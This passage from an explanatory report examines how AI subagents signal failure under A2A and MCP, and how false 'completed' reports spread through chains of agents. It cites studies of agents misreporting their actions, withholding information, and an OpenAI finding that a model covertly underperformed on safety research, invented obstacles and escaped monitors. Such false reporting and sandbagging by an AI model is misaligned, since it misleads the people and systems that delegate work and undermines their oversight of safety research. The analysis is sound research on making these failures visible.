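| Input-required | The agent needs more input | Yes, once the input arrives |
| Auth-required | The agent needs authentication to proceed | Yes, after authentication |
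| Completed | The task finished successfully | No |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | No |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | No |
| Canceled | The task ended early because of a cancellation | No |

The *input-required* status gives a subagent a standard way to make a counter-proposal. For example, a robot that needs a key can ask for one and keep the task open. The *auth-required* status separates missing credentials from missing skill, which FIPA's *refuse* did not. It does not cover every lack of permission, because logging in will not help a robot whose role bars it from an area.

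The rejected state covers much more, because an agent can use it when it "can't or won't proceed", either when the task arrives or later. So r2 cannot tell from the state whether r3 was unable or unwilling, or even whether r3 made an attempt. If r3 tries the stairs, finds them blocked and gives up, it could reasonably report either failed or rejected.

The status of an A2A task holds only the state, a message and a timestamp, with no code for the reason a task failed. The message can contain structured data, so two developers could agree on their own codes, and A2A lets agents declare such extensions. Without an agreement, the reason is free text. Free text is less of a handicap than it was for earlier agents, because a language model can read an explanation its developers did not foresee. But ordinary software that decides whether to retry a task may look only at the state.

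Some implementations also merge states. Corti, a healthcare AI company, keeps rejected and auth-required separate on one of its two interfaces, but on the other it converts both to failed and adds a message describing the problem. A requester that reads only the state on the second interface could abandon a task that just needed a login. By contrast, AG2, a framework for building agents, raises a different error for each of the three states.

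A subagent can also reply with a plain message instead of creating a task, which A2A allows for quick requests. If r3 declines this way, its refusal has no task state, and r2's software handles it like an answer.

### The error flag for tool calls

When r3 calls a tool through MCP, the call can fail in two ways. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, defines a protocol error as a problem with the request or the server, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means that the tool received the call but could not fulfil it. The server reports this as an ordinary result with the isError flag set to true and an explanation in the content.

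The flag is meant for the model, which can read the explanation and try again, for example with a corrected date. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing tool execution errors to the model but makes this optional for protocol errors. *Errors*, the protocol's guide for programmers, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". Calling a missing tool is a protocol error, so the developer has to decide what the model learns about it.

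isError is also only a yes-or-no flag. It covers a service that is down, an invalid input and a breach of a business rule, although the agent should wait in the first case, correct the input in the second and probably stop in the third. MCP does have a separate result for a tool that needs more input before it can finish.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for long-running calls, in which the server returns a task for the client to check later. The "failed" status applies only to protocol errors, so a tool call that returns isError: true ends as "completed". Vaswani (2026) confirms this for the July 2026 version in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*. The project's earlier documentation for C# programmers counted such calls as failed. Software that still relies on the old rule and checks only the status would now treat these failures as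 successes.

The table compares the signals available in the two protocols.

| What happened | A2A state | MCP signal for a tool call | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver needs more information | Input-required | Input required | Little, since the request describes what is missing |
| The receiver is unable to do the task | Rejected or failed | isError: true, or a protocol error | Whether it is unable or unwilling |
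| The receiver is unwilling | Rejected | isError: true | Whether it is unable or unwilling |
| The receiver tried and failed | Failed or rejected | isError: true | What it tried and what it changed |
| The receiver did part of the task | No separate state | No separate signal | Which part is missing |
| The receiver wrongly reports success | Completed | isError: false | That anything went wrong |

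The problem in the last row is the most serious, because more detailed states would not help. A state records what the subagent reports, and a subagent that has misjudged or misrepresented its work will report "completed".

### How a failure turns into a fact

A failure can get lost even if no agent makes anything up. Suppose r2 asks r3 to find a safe route to the south side for a human crew, and r3 asks a third agent, r4, whether the south stairs are clear. The fire started at 13:55, and it is now 14:10.

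| Step | Source | What it knows | What it passes on | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live camera tool | The camera is offline | "Camera offline since 14:02" | isError: true |
| 2 | Image archive tool | The last stored image is from 13:40 | The image and its time | isError: false |
| 3 | r4 | The camera error and the old image | "The latest image shows the stairs clear" | Completed |
| 4 | r3 | r4's sentence | "South stairs checked and clear" | Completed |

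r2 then sends the crew up the stairs. r4's sentence is true, but it leaves out that the image is older than the fire. r3 shortens it to a claim about the stairs as they are now, which nobody has checked. The only error signal went to r4, and both A2A tasks ended as completed.

r2 has little chance of noticing. As Ghumare explains, A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so a requester does not see its tools, memory or plan. r2 may not know that r4 exists. It could ask r3 how it knows the stairs are clear, but r3 has only r4's sentence. An AgentSpeak agent would at least have tagged the belief with r3's name. A language model receives the report as text among other text, and it can easily repeat the claim without its source.

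r4 could have prevented this by marking its task as failed and attaching the old image, with its time, as an artifact. But A2A has no state for a partial answer, and a model that has found something relevant may judge that it has completed the task.

### Evidence from multi-agent systems and users

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators read about 150 records of language-model agents working in teams and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Agreement between annotators was high (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

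A receiving agent may withhold information that the delegating agent needs. In one example, a supervising agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but it uses the email address anyway and does not tell the supervisor. The login fails. The phone agent had the information needed to correct the request, so the failure was due to poor communication as much as to lack of ability.

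For reports to people, the largest count comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of agents mishandling delegated work. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. About one in six involved a false account of some kind:

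| What the agent misrepresented | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| The actions it had taken | 679 | 10.3% |
| The state of its environment | 213 | 3.2% |
| Its own tools or abilities | 204 | 3.1% |
| The sources it cited | 52 | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **1,148** | **17.3%** |

One agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but it had failed to update one of them properly. False reports can also understate what an agent can do. Another agent told its user that it could not send email, although it had a Gmail connection. An orchestrator that believed such a refusal would look for another subagent it did not need.

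These shares do not measure how often agents give false reports. Mittal and colleagues excluded simple failures of ability, so the percentages are shares of complaints about conduct, not of all delegated tasks. People who post on Reddit may also favour unusual or frustrating cases, and they can report a false account only after discovering it. The taxonomy has no separate category for a report that never arrives. The language model that sorted the posts was precise but missed about a third of the failures human annotators found.

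A follow-up study by Mittal and colleagues, which asked 73 experienced users to rate several kinds of failure, supports the concern about undiscovered cases. Participants tended to expect the more serious kinds to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and false accounts of actions were among the kinds they rated both serious and hard to notice. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

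Both groups were people, who can open a file and check it. No comparable count exists for reports from one agent to another. Tests of false success claims, such as those in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, show that agents conceal failures in experiments, but they mostly examine a single agent's final answer. Mittal and colleagues found the same gap more broadly, with only 20 of the 214 papers, benchmarks, workshops and other research resources they identified concerning agents that act for a user and are judged by that user's expectations.

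### Letting the subagent stop

A subagent is more likely to report a problem if stopping is one of its standard options. Zhang (2026), in *ScopeAct*, built this into a system that operates Android phones. A large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, divides the job into subgoals and gives each one a completion condition, such as a saved expense appearing on the screen. A faster and cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, then carries out the subgoals. At each step it must choose one of three things:

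- an action from a list that the software has prepared, such as tapping a button;
- DONE, which reports that the completion condition holds;
- BREAK, which reports that it cannot proceed reliably.

BREAK returns control to the large model, which looks at the current screen and the record of actions and revises the plan. Zhang calls this a rescue. The software can also trigger a rescue if the screen keeps repeating, progress stalls or the small model has taken 12 actions on a subgoal. Before accepting a DONE signal, the software checks it, for example by confirming that the model has entered all the required text. When every subgoal is finished, the large model compares the phone's final state with the original request.

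Zhang tested the system on 348 tasks and then removed parts of it. The figures below allow up to 100 actions per task.

| Version | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.3% | $0.104 | 98 seconds |
| No rescue | 60.3% | $0.045 | 57 seconds |
| No final review | 74.4% | $0.060 | 75 seconds |
| No automatic interruptions | 95.1% | $0.110 | 104 seconds |

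The small model's BREAK signal triggered 296 of the 414 rescues, and the software triggered the other 118. The version without rescue ended a task at the first interruption, whether the model or the software caused it. The 36-point difference between that version and the full system therefore measures the value of responding to a reported problem, not the value of BREAK alone. To measure the signal itself, Zhang would have had to remove BREAK and leave the automatic interruptions in place.

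When Zhang replaced Luna with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, use of BREAK fell from 0.85 to 0.02 times per task. The system still completed 89.9 percent of tasks under the loose limit, but only 57.8 percent under the benchmark's official limit on actions, compared with 81.0 percent for Luna. A subagent that rarely reports trouble may therefore waste many steps even if the system eventually recovers. The two models differ in other ways, so BREAK may account for only part of the gap.

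ScopeAct also has an advantage over r2, because its large model has access to the phone's screen and can use it to work out what happened if BREAK arrives without a useful explanation. An orchestrator that delegates to an opaque agent through A2A depends much more on the reason it receives.

### Checking the result separately

ScopeAct's final review is a form of separate verification. It raised the completion rate from 74.4 to 96.3 percent and added about four cents and 23 seconds to each task. Part of this gain came from the review supplying answers to questions, which the small model could not write. Zhang therefore also examined 254 tasks without such answers that the version with no review had ended after finishing the planned subgoals. Only the full system solved 56 of these tasks, and only the version without review solved one. In those 56, finishing the planned subgoals had not completed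 the task.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters more as the number of subtasks grows. Suppose that a subagent completes 80 percent of its subtasks and always reports those successes. When it fails, it still reports success 30 percent of the time. The chance that a reported success is real is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 93 percent

A 93 percent chance that a reported success is real looks acceptable for one subtask, but if an orchestrator combines five independent subtasks, all reported as successful, the chance that all five succeeded is only 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent. A checker that catches four in five false reports and never rejects a true one would raise the chance to 98.5 percent for one subtask and about 93 percent for all five.

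The checker needs its own access to the evidence. If r2 gave another model only r3's sentence about the stairs, that model would find nothing wrong with it. It would have to see the image and know when it was taken, or look at the stairs through another camera. Checking the format is not enough either, because a result can have the structure that a tool's developer specified through MCP and still falsely state that the stairs are clear. Cemri and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a team of agents that wrote a chess program. The agents checked that the code compiled but did not test it against the rules of chess, and it contained bugs.

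*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes building verification into the request. An orchestrator should delegate a subtask only if it can check the outcome, and should divide the subtask further if it cannot. For example, r2 might ask for a photograph of the stairs taken within the last minute instead of asking whether they are clear. Ordinary software could then reject the 13:40 image by its timestamp, without relying on r4's judgement.

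For longer chains, they propose that each agent check the work of the agent it delegated to and pass a signed statement of the result back up the chain. r3 would have to verify r4's answer and sign it. r2 could then see who vouched for the stairs, which would support the kind of accountability that Baldoni and colleagues designed for organisations of agents. But r3 could sign after a careless check, since a signature proves only where a statement came from. They also sketch an addition to A2A that would let a request specify what proof the requester expects. The paper offers these proposals as a framework and does not measure their effect.

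Mittal and colleagues recommend something similar for people who delegate to agents. They suggest that the software supply evidence, such as screenshots or short video replays, so that users do not have to rely on the agent's own account. This evidence is harder for an agent to misstate, although someone still has to look at it.

### Unwillingness that looks like inability

Verification can show that work is missing or poor, but not whether the subagent tried. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

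OpenAI compared matched coding tasks, describing the work as safety research in one version and as research to make models more capable in the other. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capability description. The model did not state that it was refusing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Because the tasks were matched, a lack of skill does not explain the drop. OpenAI found that it was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The drop grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its systems for monitoring misbehaviour mostly missed the drop.

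In OpenAI's view, an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The fault was therefore often that the agent hid its objection. An orchestrator that receives an open refusal can ask a person to decide, explain the purpose of the work or choose another subagent. If the refusal is covert, the orchestrator will probably conclude that the subagent lacks the skill or that the task is too hard. In research, a team may even abandon a safety method that proper testing would have shown to work.

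An orchestrator would struggle to detect such a gap from its own records. Both completion rates are low, so a poor result is unsurprising under either description. Distinguishing 10 percent from 16 percent at a 5 percent significance level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, takes about 490 independent graded items under each description. A developer can run that comparison before releasing a model, but an orchestrator that delegates a few subtasks cannot. The comparison also works only if the tester thinks to vary the feature of the task that the model objects to.

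The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol has a state for an agent that "won't proceed", so a subagent that has doubts about a task has a standard way to decline it. Whether it uses that state depends partly on whether its training rewarded declining. If the subagent submits weak work instead, the orchestrator will probably receive it with the status "completed".
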